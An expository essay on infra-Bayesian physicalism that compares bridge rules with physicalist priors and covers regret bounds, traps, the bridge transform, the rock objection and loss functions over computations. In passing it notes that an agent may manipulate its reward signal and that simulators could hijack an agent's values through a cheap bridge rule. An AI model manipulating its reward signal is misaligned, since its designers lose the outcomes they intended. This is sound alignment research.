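The theorem allows the errors to come at any time, but an agent that has already seen many images should have little left to learn about its camera. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds future errors by roughly the number of bits needed to describe the truth to someone who has the data so far. The exact bounds have extra terms because some unlikely sequences of data mislead the predictor.

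This is a strong defense of using a bridge rule despite the extra errors. If the agent only has to predict, and all errors are about equally bad, a few thousand errors hardly matter.

### From predicting to acting

Kosoy and Appel answered that the amount of data practical algorithms need may grow faster than the description length. Their first example was the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the result of the one it chose. Regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. A common method, Thompson sampling, draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

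According to the 2021 post, the number of rounds needed for a given regret bound grows as the square of the entropy, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. The post attributed this to Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, but their published result implies something milder. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, considered problems in which d numbers describe each action and the average reward is a weighted sum of them. They proved that the expected regret over T rounds is at most

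√(H · d · T / 2),

where H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best. Dividing by T shows that the average regret per round is at most ε once T reaches H · d / (2ε²). The number of rounds therefore grows in proportion to the entropy. With d = 2 and ε = 0.1, an entropy of 10 requires 1,000 rounds and an entropy of 20 requires 2,000, whereas a square law would require 4,000. A square appears only if d grows along with H.

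Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, says that regret in bandits grows as the square root of the entropy, which agrees with this calculation. H covers only uncertainty about which action is best, so if two bridge rules recommend the same action, the agent doesn't need to find out which is right.

The second example, a password, is more convincing. An agent types binary digits into a terminal and gets a reward only if the whole password is correct. After a wrong password, it starts again. The rules are simple, so the game with an n-digit password takes only about n bits to describe, but the agent has to try about half of the 2^n possibilities on average. The last column of the table is for a predictor that observes the attempts and is given everything except the password.

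| Digits | Possible passwords | Average attempts | Upper limit on prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 500 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 537 million | 30 |

A limit on prediction errors does not limit how much reward the agent loses. The predictor makes few errors because it predicts that each attempt will fail, which is nearly always correct. The agent can predict just as accurately and still go half a million attempts without a reward.

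*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) gives a more general form of Russo and Van Roy's bound, √(Γ̄ · H · T). Here Γ̄ is the information ratio, which measures how much reward the agent gives up for the information it gains. The first attempt at a 20-digit binary password provides about 0.00002 bits of information on average, so the ratio is very large even though H is only 20 bits.

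But this is a problem of learning in general, and a physicalist agent at the same terminal would need just as many attempts. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists password games among the difficulties of stating guarantees for any learner, and treats the privileged position of Cartesian agents as a separate problem. Most of a bridge rule is also unlike a password, because its parts can be tested separately. One image can rule out thousands of wrong decoders, and a small movement of a motor usually has a visible effect.

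Kosoy and Appel's third answer was that errors can be rare but important. A single error about a cliff may destroy an agent that could make 12,437 harmless errors about pixel values and lose little. Irreversible errors threaten every kind of learner, but bridge rules add to the danger by giving the simulators' hypothesis a head start. They also weaken the consensus defense, because if the true hypothesis is 500 bits behind, an agent that consults it must also consult so many others that some will nearly always disagree.

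Only the last of the three answers gives a reason to object to bridge rules in particular, and that reason has more to do with the harm a few errors can do than with the speed of learning.

### What would count as learning faster?

Kosoy told Filan that physicalism mostly provides something "similar to having a better prior". The error theorem doesn't apply to physicalist agents, because it is about a single probability distribution over a stream of data. A physicalist agent's hypotheses are sets of contributions that contain no data stream, and the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. If the theorem did apply, the limit on errors in the camera example would fall from 21,437 to 9,000.

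To show that such an agent learns, someone would have to prove a regret bound of the form

Loss(agent's policy, Θ) − lowest possible loss under Θ ≤ ε(Θ, N)

for every hypothesis Θ in some large class, where the losses are averages per time step and ε shrinks to zero as the number of steps, N, grows. To show that it learns faster than a Cartesian agent, ε would have to depend on the length of the physical description alone, 9,000 bits in the example, and be smaller than the best bound for a Cartesian agent in the same universe.

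The possibility that the agent doesn't exist complicates this. If the universe runs G with a probability of only 0.001 and losses lie between 0 and 1, then even a terrible policy might have a regret of no more than 0.001. A useful bound has to be stricter when the agent is unlikely to exist, so that it constrains how well the agent does if it exists.

Kosoy and Appel did not prove a regret bound in 2021, but they expected one to hold in a simple case where an experiment reveals the true hypothesis with little loss. Suppose the experiment takes one step and adds at most 1 unit of loss, and the agent then follows the best policy for the universe it has discovered. The experiment adds at most 0.001 to the average loss over 1,000 steps, and at most 0.0001 over 10,000. The agent has to trust its memory of the result, so a proof of the bound would also support the fair counterfactual.

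In general, no such experiment exists, because some actions can't be undone. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step, whatever the agent does next, and action B leads to +1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Compared with the best choice, an agent that picks A with probability p loses an average of 2p per step in the first environment and 2(1 − p) in the second. At least one of these losses is 1 or more, however long the agent runs.

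Learning theorists call such irreversible states traps. Because of them, AIXI has no regret bound that covers all computable environments. A physicalist agent has the same problem, since a universe described without reference to an observer still contains traps.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy later proposed a definition of physicalist learning that avoids traps. The agent starts with a fixed prior about physics and learns facts about computable mathematics instead. It can explore these safely because a wrong guess about a program's output does no lasting damage, and it can run the program to check.

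For example, a robot has to decide whether to walk across a frozen lake. It can't learn by trying, because it might fall in. If its prior about physics includes how the strength of ice depends on thickness and temperature, the robot can simulate thousands of crossings before it takes a step. With enough computing time, it should choose about as well as an ideal Bayesian planner with the same prior. If that prior is wrong about ice, the robot may still fall in.

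The proposed agent has three parts:

- The simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever programs the learner requests.
- The learner chooses these programs, studies their outputs, and finally writes a program for the controller.
- The controller runs that program, receiving the agent's observations and choosing its actions.

During training, the learner works only with the simulator and sees nothing of the outside world. The controller takes over in deployment. For each amount of training, the regret bound takes the agent's loss minus the lowest loss that any other behavior at that amount could have achieved. The average of these differences must shrink to zero as the maximum amount of training grows. The definition also multiplies the permitted regret by the probability that the agent exists, which solves the problem of the agent with a 0.001 chance of existing.

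The learner can make random choices, because if it tested programs at predictable points, the worst case would include hypotheses that behave well at those points and badly everywhere else. Random choices create another problem in a large universe, because with enough copies of the agent, even a very unlikely choice will happen somewhere. The definition therefore gives only a small penalty to a policy that is close to one with a low loss.

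The definition also ignores side effects of the simulations. A computer running them uses electricity and gives off heat, and the simulated events can themselves matter to a physicalist agent. If the robot simulated a person drowning, an agent that cares about such computations would count that as a real loss. But an agent that had to worry about every simulation could not experiment freely. Kosoy suggested that the agent might reduce the remaining danger by modifying itself, if its designers gave it the means.

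This proposal is a definition, and Kosoy did not prove that any algorithm satisfies it. Even a proof would not settle whether physicalist agents learn faster, because the prior about physics is fixed in advance. The bound would therefore not measure how many observations the agent needs to identify its universe, which is the step a bridge rule would slow down.

### Bounds for agents with a boundary

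Infra-Bayesian learning theory has advanced further for Cartesian agents. In a master's thesis, Kosoy analyzed regret in an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) then developed a general theory in which each hypothesis assigns a convex set of probability distributions to each action. In one example, a household robot can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well, but has only a set of possibilities for what people will do.

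They measure regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. For tasks divided into separate episodes, they proved that the total regret over T episodes is at most about

H · √(S³ · A · T),

where H is now the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The regret per episode thus falls as 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. With an earlier bound, which grew as T^(2/3), it took eight times as many. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could match its dependence on T.

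These bounds don't cover the physicalist setting. They apply to agents whose actions and observations are part of every hypothesis and whose reward is a known function of them. Each new episode also gives these agents a fresh start, which removes the worst traps. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still described the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest hole in the physicalist theory.

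The Cartesian results also suggest that an agent could learn quickly by using partial models. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, so a Cartesian agent might learn some useful regularities in its camera images without a complete theory of physics or a complete bridge rule. Appel and Kosoy expect such partial models to be much easier to specify and learn in rich environments. If they are right, the Cartesian alternative to physicalism learns faster than AIXI.

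### The cost of computing the transform

An agent that needs fewer observations might still need more computing time. Kosoy and Appel argued that bridge rules increase the computation needed, because an agent has to test more hypotheses when the true one is longer. An agent that tries every program in order of length has to try about 2^12,437 times as many if the true one is 12,437 bits longer.

A physicalist agent avoids those programs but has to apply the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses. With ten programs that each output one bit, Γ has 1,024 members and about 10^308 subsets. Listing the weights that a contribution assigns to pairs (γ, α) would take about 10^311 numbers for each physical state. The remapping condition also has to hold for all 1,024^1,024 (about 10^3,082) functions from Γ to Γ.

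The computation has some shortcuts. If a list of linear inequalities defines Θ, one can find the worst function for each inequality by choosing the worst replacement for each γ separately, which takes about a million comparisons instead of 10^3,082. For a single one-bit program, the smallest probability that it is realized is a total variation distance. But Γ still doubles with each added one-bit program, and a realistic agent would have to consider a great many programs. Kosoy and Appel left the transform's computational complexity as an open question, so nobody can yet say whether a physicalist agent would save more time on its search than it would spend on the transform.

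## Are the bits saved, or moved elsewhere?

In the camera example, removing the bridge rule shortens the true hypothesis from 21,437 bits to 9,000. But a physicalist agent also uses its own source code and a set of beliefs connecting programs to physics, neither of which is in a Cartesian prior, and the missing 12,437 bits might be in either. Whether a universe runs a program might also depend on what the agent already believes, in which case the transform would not be finding anything in the universe.

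### The agent's own code

The Solomonoff prior is universal, meaning that if a program of p bits computes some other prior, the Solomonoff prior gives every sequence of data at least about 2^−p times the weight that the other prior does. A selfish physicalist agent cares only about its own history, so its beliefs amount to an unusual prior over streams of actions and observations. It might therefore seem that AIXI's prior already includes physicalism, and that using it would lead to just a few extra errors.

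Kosoy and Appel rejected this in 2021. A program that computes the unusual prior has to contain G, because its predictions depend on which universes run G and on which histories. If a universe runs G on several histories, the program also has to contain the loss function. AIXI has no finite source code to include. For a computable agent whose code is 100,000 bits long, as in the towel example, the physicalist prior would have weight of about 2^−100,000. A bridge rule of 12,437 bits is much shorter, so a Cartesian agent would locate its camera by address instead.

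This penalty is larger for more intelligent agents. Kosoy and Appel measure intelligence in bits, by how rarely a randomly drawn policy does as well as the agent's. If the draws favor simple policies, the policy of a K-bit program is drawn with probability at least about 2^−K, and it does as well as itself. The program's score therefore can't exceed K by more than a constant, so a score of 100,000 bits requires about that much code. With limited computing time, an intelligent agent's program might be short. Kosoy and Appel suspected that a similar penalty would then come from the number of environment states a Cartesian hypothesis needs for the translation.

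Somebody had to write the physicalist agent's code, G, and specifying it takes bits. But the agent uses the same code to search every universe, and adding 100,000 bits to every hypothesis leaves their relative weights unchanged. Bridge rules don't cancel in this way, because the rule for a camera on Earth may be much longer than the rule for a message from simulators. So G locates the agent, as a bridge rule would, but adds the same number of bits to every hypothesis.

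The penalty also applies in the opposite direction, when Kosoy and Appel translate a Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis. The physical states are then sequences such as "left, green, right". The hypothesis has to specify that G, and not some other program, outputs the actions in these sequences, which again requires G's code. An intelligent physicalist agent therefore gives little prior weight to a world with a real boundary around the agent.

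Kosoy and Appel considered measuring description length relative to the agent's own code, so that any hypothesis could refer to G without adding to its length. This is circular, because the agent's code contains the prior and the prior now refers to the code, but they thought quining could probably solve that. The Cartesian and physicalist views would then be roughly equivalent for selfish agents, and a Cartesian algorithm could do physicalist reasoning.

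However, the towel problem would probably return. A law that changes physics when the agent's camera goes black needed extra bits mostly to specify G, and now G would add none. The physicalist agent's advantage therefore depends on letting the agent use G to search a universe without adding bits, while still counting the length of G in any law that mentions it. This is reasonable if the laws of nature don't depend on observers, which is also the assumption that made the towel example persuasive.

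Kosoy conceded to Filan that Cartesian agents might discover physicalism with the help of a computer. For those agents, the 100,000-bit penalty nearly disappears. Suppose a 50-bit command makes the computer run a program that behaves like the agent. A hypothesis can then use the command in place of the agent's source code, which reduces the penalty from 100,000 bits to 50 plus the length of the search code. Kosoy was "still a little confused" about this but expected an agent that started as a physicalist to keep some advantages. If Kosoy's concession is right, physicalism saves the most bits for agents that can't run anything like themselves.

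### Who connects programs to physics?

The transform can find G in a universe only if the hypothesis makes physical states depend on G's output. Filan asked whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that nobody does, because the agent starts with a broad prior over hypotheses that connect physical states to programs in many different ways, or not at all, and evidence narrows them down. Kosoy suggested adapting the Solomonoff prior by letting its programs consult an oracle, a source of answers that the hypothesis leaves unspecified. The oracle would supply the Knightian uncertainty.

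This settles who chooses the connection, but not how many bits it takes to describe. A simplicity prior gives less weight to connections with longer descriptions, just as it does with bridge rules. Nobody has calculated the number of bits, but the figures from the camera example show what it depends on.

A hypothesis could include an explicit claim that certain charges in a certain chip, decoded in a certain way, represent the output of G. It would then contain the pointer, the decoder and G itself, for a total of 9,000 + 12,437 + 100,000 = 121,437 bits. That is 100,000 bits more than the Cartesian hypothesis it was meant to improve on.

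Alternatively, the connection can follow from the laws. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls such connections "often quite natural" and gives the example of a grid of cells that follow a fixed rule. Different histories of the grid correspond to different answers to the question of how it evolves under that rule. Let U be the program that computes the grid's history from the rule and the starting row. The connection can then be specified by adding that the physical history is whatever U outputs, which takes few bits because the hypothesis already includes the rule and the starting row.

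Suppose a robot on this grid runs G, and its motor cell turns black if it moves left and white if it moves right. The outputs of U and G(red) can be combined in four ways:

| Motor cell in U's output | Output of G(red) | Compatible with how the robot works? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Left | Yes |
| Black | Right | No |
| White | Left | No |
| White | Right | Yes |

If the agent treats all four combinations as possible, a black motor cell is compatible with both outputs of G(red), and G may be unrealized. If the agent knows that only the first and last are possible, a record of the motor cell is also a record of G's output, and G is realized. The connection between U and G is a mathematical fact that follows from the rule and the starting row, so the hypothesis about physics doesn't need to mention the robot.

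The agent then works out its location instead of having it specified, so the location adds no bits to the physical hypothesis. The agent can do this without using its camera. In Kosoy's later definition of learning, the agent runs simulations during training to discover mathematical facts like this one.

But working out the connection may take an impossible amount of computation. In the camera example, the agent would have to start from the laws and initial conditions and derive that a planet eventually forms with a computer running G. An agent that can't do this has to guess, perhaps by assuming that a particular chip behaves like G. If its prior over mathematical hypotheses also favors short ones, that guess could take as many bits as a bridge rule. So an ideal agent that can derive the connection saves the bits, but a realistic agent may need some of them as well as computing time. Existing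 examples don't test this. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes, Γ in a toy example may contain only the agent's own responses, so there is no separate program for physics from which to derive them.

A prior that Kosoy sketched later presents the same choice. Each hypothesis is a program that can look up the outputs of other programs in two computational universes, γ and γ′. It decides whether γ′ belongs to the manifest facts α when γ is the true universe, and it may exclude γ′ only if at least one lookup gave different answers for γ and γ′. A hypothesis has to contain G's code to look up G directly. It can be short if it looks up U instead, but the agent still needs mathematics to get from U to G.

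### Are physical states needed at all?

This later sketch has no physical states Φ. A reader of the 2021 post had already asked what Φ was for, since the agent drops it before calculating losses. Kosoy replied that beliefs about γ alone would not be enough, because the loss function and the counterfactuals also depend on α. The agent could start with beliefs about pairs (γ, α), but the choice of prior matters. Kosoy thought the right one was arguably a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, passed through the bridge transform.

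While answering, Kosoy noticed that a simplicity prior directly over pairs (γ, α) might be about the same as one over physicalist hypotheses, if it allowed only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged. This is plausible because a fixed amount of extra code can turn either kind of description into the other. Given a physicalist hypothesis, one can apply the transform and discard Φ. Given an allowed belief about pairs, one can use the manifest facts as the physical states, and applying the transform returns the same belief because the transform is idempotent. So Φ probably does not account for the missing bits.

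Kosoy concluded that the theory might not need Φ but would still need the transform, and left open whether specifying the best prior would require Φ. The 2025 revision defines hypotheses directly on pairs (γ, α), and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats Φ only as a means of producing these hypotheses. Physics may still be the easiest way to find short hypotheses, since people already know how to write short laws for fields and particles.

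### Does it matter who is asking?

If a hypothesis allows only one output for a program, that output is manifest in every physical state. Kosoy told another reader that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, "the answer is always yes". That answer seems to be a fact about the person asking rather than about the universe.

Kosoy and Appel's defense is that an agent's memory of an output is itself a physical record of it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states the same idea as a rule that a hypothesis can't contain the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it. A calculator or a person doing mental arithmetic is enough, and even 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid would do.

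The defense works best for facts that the agent has learned. If designers write a fact into an agent's prior, the agent's memory is not evidence that anything computed the fact, although the designers' brains may have done so. The agent also has to be right. Suppose it becomes certain that the number of primes below a billion is odd. Someone who knows that the number is even will regard the agent's memory as a record of a mistake and can't agree that an odd count is manifest, because α must contain the true computational universe.

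In a universe without the agent, the agent's certainty makes programs count as realized even if nothing computes them. This usually doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it changes the loss by the same amount under every policy. It matters more when two agents disagree about which facts are manifest, because they could have the same loss function and still assign different losses to the same world. Kosoy and Appel therefore wanted an AI and its user to agree on those facts.

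An agent's ignorance can also affect the answer, more so under the 2025 transform than under the 2021 original. If a hypothesis allows every combination of programs' outputs and physical states, the 2021 transform leaves open which programs run. Under the 2025 version, the same hypothesis implies that there is "absolutely no connection between computations and physics", as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* puts it. An agent that merely lacks a theory of how programs affect the world would then be sure that nothing in the world depends on them.

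### Can a rock compute everything?

Philosophers have long tried to say when a physical system performs a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) begins with the simple mapping account, which grew out of Hilary Putnam's work. On this account, a system performs a computation if its physical states can be matched to computational states so that the two change in corresponding ways.

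This is very easy to satisfy. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and then 13. If 10 and 12 stand for 0, and 11 and 13 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate, which turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, produces the same sequence if its output feeds back into its input. In 1988, Putnam generalized this trick to argue that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. If he is right, we learn nothing about a brain or a laptop by saying that it computes.

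David Chalmers and Jack Copeland replied that a real computer must also do the right thing in situations that don't arise. A NOT gate would output a 1 whenever it received a 0, but a rock at 10 degrees in the evening would cool instead of warming to 11. Causal accounts add that the earlier state must cause the later one, whereas the sun warms the rock.

The bridge transform counterfactually varies the program's output and compares the resulting physical worlds, whereas Chalmers and Copeland vary the physical state and consider what the system would do next. The rock would warm in the same way if the NOT gate's fourth output were 0 instead of 1, so its warming is no evidence that the universe runs this program.

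But a hypothesis can contain a connection as arbitrary as Putnam's mapping. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, a rock's temperature at noon is an even number of degrees exactly when a certain program outputs 0. The transform takes this connection as given, so according to the transform, the rock's universe runs the program.

Evidence and simplicity have to rule out such hypotheses. If a simple rule connects twenty rocks to twenty one-bit programs in this way, an agent can test it by running the programs and measuring the rocks. Without a real connection, all twenty would match only about once in a million tries. Somebody could choose the connections after seeing the results, but listing which rocks are reversed would take about 20 bits and would not help predict the twenty-first rock. Copeland made a similar objection to Putnam's mappings, which people can construct only after they know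 what the system did.

The transform therefore still needs a simplicity prior to answer the rock objection. Under UDASSA, a vat of water doesn't count as an implementation of a mind because the decoder would be too long. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the rock doesn't count because the connection would be too long or would make false predictions. Strange interpretations take extra bits in both theories, and in infra-Bayesian physicalism the ordinary ones avoid this only if they follow from the laws of physics.

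The transform also counts more systems as computing than many philosophers would accept. On the mechanistic account, a computer is a system of organized parts whose function is to process something according to rules, so a grid of 63 pebbles computes nothing. The transform requires only that the physical record depend on the program's output. If the physical history is whatever U outputs, a rock also helps to realize the program that calculates how the rock warms up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "limited pancomputationalism" for the view that every physical system performs at least one computation, and warns that being able to model a system on a computer doesn't make the system a computer. The transform's broad criterion does little harm when locating an agent, because a rock that computes its own warming still isn't running G.

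### A formalism without the intuitions

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different objection in a forum exchange with Kosoy. Soares granted that the theory gives consistent answers and is therefore a plausible guess, but could not arrive at it from ordinary intuitions about when a physical process reflects a logical procedure. Soares wanted a solution to resolve puzzles such as "do I switch which algorithm I'm instantiating when I drink alcohol?" Taking the theory seriously also seemed to Soares to require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

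Kosoy replied that one should judge a philosophical claim by whether it leads to an elegant and coherent mathematical theory, and whether that theory has the properties one would reasonably want and fits with other well-supported theories. If the theory lacks a desirable property, one should, in Kosoy's view, try to show that no theory could have it. Explaining people's intuitions would also provide useful evidence, but Kosoy thought the messy details of human psychology made such evidence unreliable.

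The alcohol puzzle shows that this reply leaves open which program G is the person. If G is the program a sober brain runs, a drunk brain that responds differently may not be running G. If G is a larger program that takes blood alcohol level as an input, the same program runs throughout. The transform can be applied to either program, but it does not determine which is the right one. An artificial agent with fixed source code avoids this question, but a human has to answer it before using the theory.

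On the assignment of outputs, one could reply that γ represents only the agent's uncertainty about mathematics and doesn't commit the theory to anything extra in the universe. Kosoy later renamed the theory "formal computational realism" to bring it closer to the terms of academic philosophy, and then took a stronger position, adding that it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism because it treats a physical theory as meaningless until it is combined with beliefs about computable mathematics. This position accepts much of what Soares found hard to believe.

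The theory also does not yet meet Kosoy's own standard. The strongest mathematical argument for the transform would be a list of desirable properties and a proof that only one transform has them all. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists finding such a proof as an open problem, and the 2021 and 2025 transforms can still give different answers about whether the same universe might be running a given program.

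## What can an agent value if only computations count?

The bridge transform gives a physicalist agent beliefs about which programs a universe runs. To act on them, the agent also needs a loss function. Most things people care about, such as diamonds and other people, don't look like programs, but Kosoy and Appel define every loss on computations because the agent's hypotheses may have nothing else in common.

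### Goals stated in an outdated model

An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. If it later adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, or do not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

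AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns only its reward signal, which stays the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal instead. A function φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the value of a new state is the average of the old values under that distribution. A search program looks for φ and a second function in the opposite direction that together make each model match the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings as closely as possible.

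In a small test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right end. It then discovered that the corridor had five. The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The right end therefore kept a value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as one would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, that position would have kept a value of 1, and the new middle position would have had a value of 0.503.

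De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also requires both models to have the same sensor readings and motor commands, because it uses these to match one model to the other. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from no one's point of view, so they have no such shared inputs and outputs.

### A bridge rule for values

Kosoy and Appel considered fixing one ontology of value, Φ₀, and requiring every hypothesis to include a function ν from its own physical states Φ to Φ₀. For an agent that wants paperclips, Φ₀ might list the position and color of every paperclip. A hypothesis about quantum fields would need a ν that maps states of the fields to those positions and colors. Such a ν is a bridge rule for paperclips instead of pixels, and it has the same faults.

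Suppose that ν takes 30,000 bits to specify. Since the hypothesis already contains ν, an exception that doubles the fine-structure constant when all the paperclips are red might add only 20 bits, as few as the exception for a black camera image. Without ν, the exception would first have to define paperclips in terms of fields, and would add 30,020 bits. An agent with this ν in its hypotheses might therefore avoid painting all the paperclips red.

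Simulators could exploit ν the same way they would exploit a camera's bridge rule, by writing a list of the paperclips on Earth into a few particles that are easy to specify. If reading this list took 500 bits, and the two universes were otherwise equally simple, the agent would give the simulators' universe 2^29,500 times the weight of ours. It would then try to improve whatever the simulators chose to write in those particles.

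A single procedure that found ν for every hypothesis would avoid both problems, because no hypothesis would have to contain it. De Blanc's search was an attempt at such a procedure for small models. In Kosoy and Appel's similar solution, the loss function specifies programs, and the bridge transform checks every hypothetical universe for them.

### A common domain for losses

A physicalist agent's loss is a function L(γ, α), where γ is the outputs of programs and α is the facts about them that are manifest. Both have the same meaning in every hypothesis, so when the agent adopts a better theory of physics, its beliefs about γ and α change but L does not. A definition of "paperclip" may still take 30,000 bits, but it appears once, in the loss function, and does not affect the relative weights of hypotheses.

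All physicalist agents also share this domain. A person sees with eyes and acts with muscles, while an AI might read files and send text. If each has a Cartesian loss function, the two functions apply to different kinds of histories, and someone has to translate between them to compare what the person and the AI want. Two physicalist agents want the same thing if they have the same L. Kosoy told Filan that facts about programs could also give agents with different viewpoints a common standard of truth, which would help work out what it means for an AI to answer a person honestly.

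A loss function L that refers to the agent's own program G is an exception. "Maximize my own happiness" gives each agent a different L because "my" refers to a different G, whereas "maximize Alice's happiness" gives every agent the same L.

### A selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary loss function ℓ on complete lives, which are sequences of actions and observations that last until a fixed time limit. Let X be the set of histories that some copy of the agent has really experienced: the copy's memories meet the conditions of the fair counterfactual, and its latest action is also manifest. Definition 3.1 of the 2021 post then sets

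L(γ, α) = min over h in X of ( max over complete lives d that begin with h of ℓ(d) ).

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to take a nice bath and eat tasty food. Suppose a complete life lasts three evenings, and ℓ is the fraction of evenings without a bath.

| Copy | Evenings experienced | Worst complete life | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No bath, no bath, bath | The same | 2/3 |
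| Second | Bath, bath, then the program stops | Bath, bath, no bath | 1/3 |

The agent's loss is 1/3, the loss of the better-off copy, and the first copy's two bad evenings do not add to it. X also contains the beginnings of both lives, but these do not affect the result. A shorter history allows every continuation that a longer one does, so its worst case cannot be better.

Kosoy and Appel called this definition "somewhat arbitrary". Kosoy told a reader that a loss function could instead add up terms for different programs, but that taking the minimum seemed less extreme.

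### Things the agent never sees

A Cartesian agent's loss depends only on what it does and observes, but people care about events they never witness. Kosoy told Filan that one can care about a person's suffering without seeing the person. Definition 3.2 allows for this by adding hidden states to the agent's history.

For example, a robot waters a plant in a closed greenhouse by pressing a button. The hidden state is the moisture of the soil. A program T calculates the next state from the current one, the robot's action and an action by "nature", which covers anything else that matters, such as whether the pump has power. A second rule, E, determines what the robot sees in each state, which is always the same green light.

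A history of visible and hidden events counts as real if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent really experienced the visible part.
2. Every observation in it is the one that E gives for the hidden state.
3. Every γ in α agrees that T leads from each hidden state to the next.

The loss is again that of the best real history, continued in the worst way. If the pump works, the physical state of the soil depends on what T outputs for a working pump, so the history with moist soil is real and the loss is low. If the power is off, the robot sees the same green light, but the soil stays dry and the only real history may be one with a high loss.

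T has to be complicated enough that the robot doesn't know its output in advance. Any fact that is certain under a hypothesis is manifest in every universe, so if the robot already knew T's output, the moist soil would count as real even if the greenhouse were empty.

T is also part of the definition of the hidden state, not a hypothesis about which laws the universe follows. In another version, T does not take the agent's action as an input, because the agent is part of the world that T describes. The agent then influences the outcome through the mathematical connection between G and T. If G outputs a different action, different histories of T become manifest.

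### Gliders in the Game of Life

An agent can also care about a world that does not contain it. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. In this game, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid.

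Let T_t be the program that calculates a cell's state t steps later from all the cells that could affect it. These cells form a 3-by-3 block for one step and a 5-by-5 block for two. Each input pattern counts as a separate program, so T₁ stands for 2^9 = 512 programs and T₂ for about 34 million.

Definition 3.3 considers finite patches of the game's history. A patch consists of some cells at particular times, together with their states. It counts as real if it meets two conditions:

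1. If it includes a cell at some time, it includes every cell at every earlier time that could have affected it.
2. Every γ in α agrees that T gives each cell in the patch its stated value, starting from any earlier time.

For a single cell at time 2, the patch must include 9 cells at time 1 and 25 at time 0, so it has 35 cells. The manifest facts must fix eleven outputs: T₁ for each of the nine cells at time 1, and both T₁ and T₂ for the final cell. If α contains a computational universe in which even one of these outputs is different, the patch is not real.

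The loss equals the loss of the best real patch when the rest of the game's history is filled in as badly as possible. Bad surroundings can't destroy a glider inside the patch, because the patch already includes everything that could have affected it. For example, a glider at time 4 with a border of dead cells fills a 5-by-5 block, and its patch has 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 + 169 = 445 cells.

This definition counts gliders in an unexpected way. No rule determines the cells at time 0, so a patch with any number of gliders at that time is real even if nobody computes anything. Later gliders require computation, but computing one may be enough to make many real. The inputs to T are patterns without positions, so if a 445-cell patch is real, the same patch shifted a thousand cells to the right is real too, and so is a patch that contains both. A million shifted patches contain a million gliders. An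 agent that wanted as many gliders as possible at time 4 could therefore get them all by computing one.

This matches Kosoy's statement to Soares that two exact copies count as one unless they are part of a larger computation. A long interaction between many gliders is such a computation. The state of a cell at time 100 can depend on 201 × 201 = 40,401 cells at time 0. α has to fix T's output for that whole pattern, and shifted copies of smaller patches do not fix it. A loss function based on long interactions would therefore give the agent more to do than one that counts gliders.

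### Which physics defines a diamond?

An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. Classical physics could define it by properties such as hardness and density, and quantum mechanics by its structure, in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. The two definitions might pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in a universe where another substance is just as hard and dense. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition with no single right answer.

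A theory of physics then replaces the rules of the Game of Life. A history that contains diamonds is real if the universe realizes the program that calculates that history from its initial conditions. Kosoy and Appel think human values could work similarly, with a "theory of people" in place of physics. Kosoy suggested to Filan that a person who cares about others might value programs that represent individuals, or one program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it.

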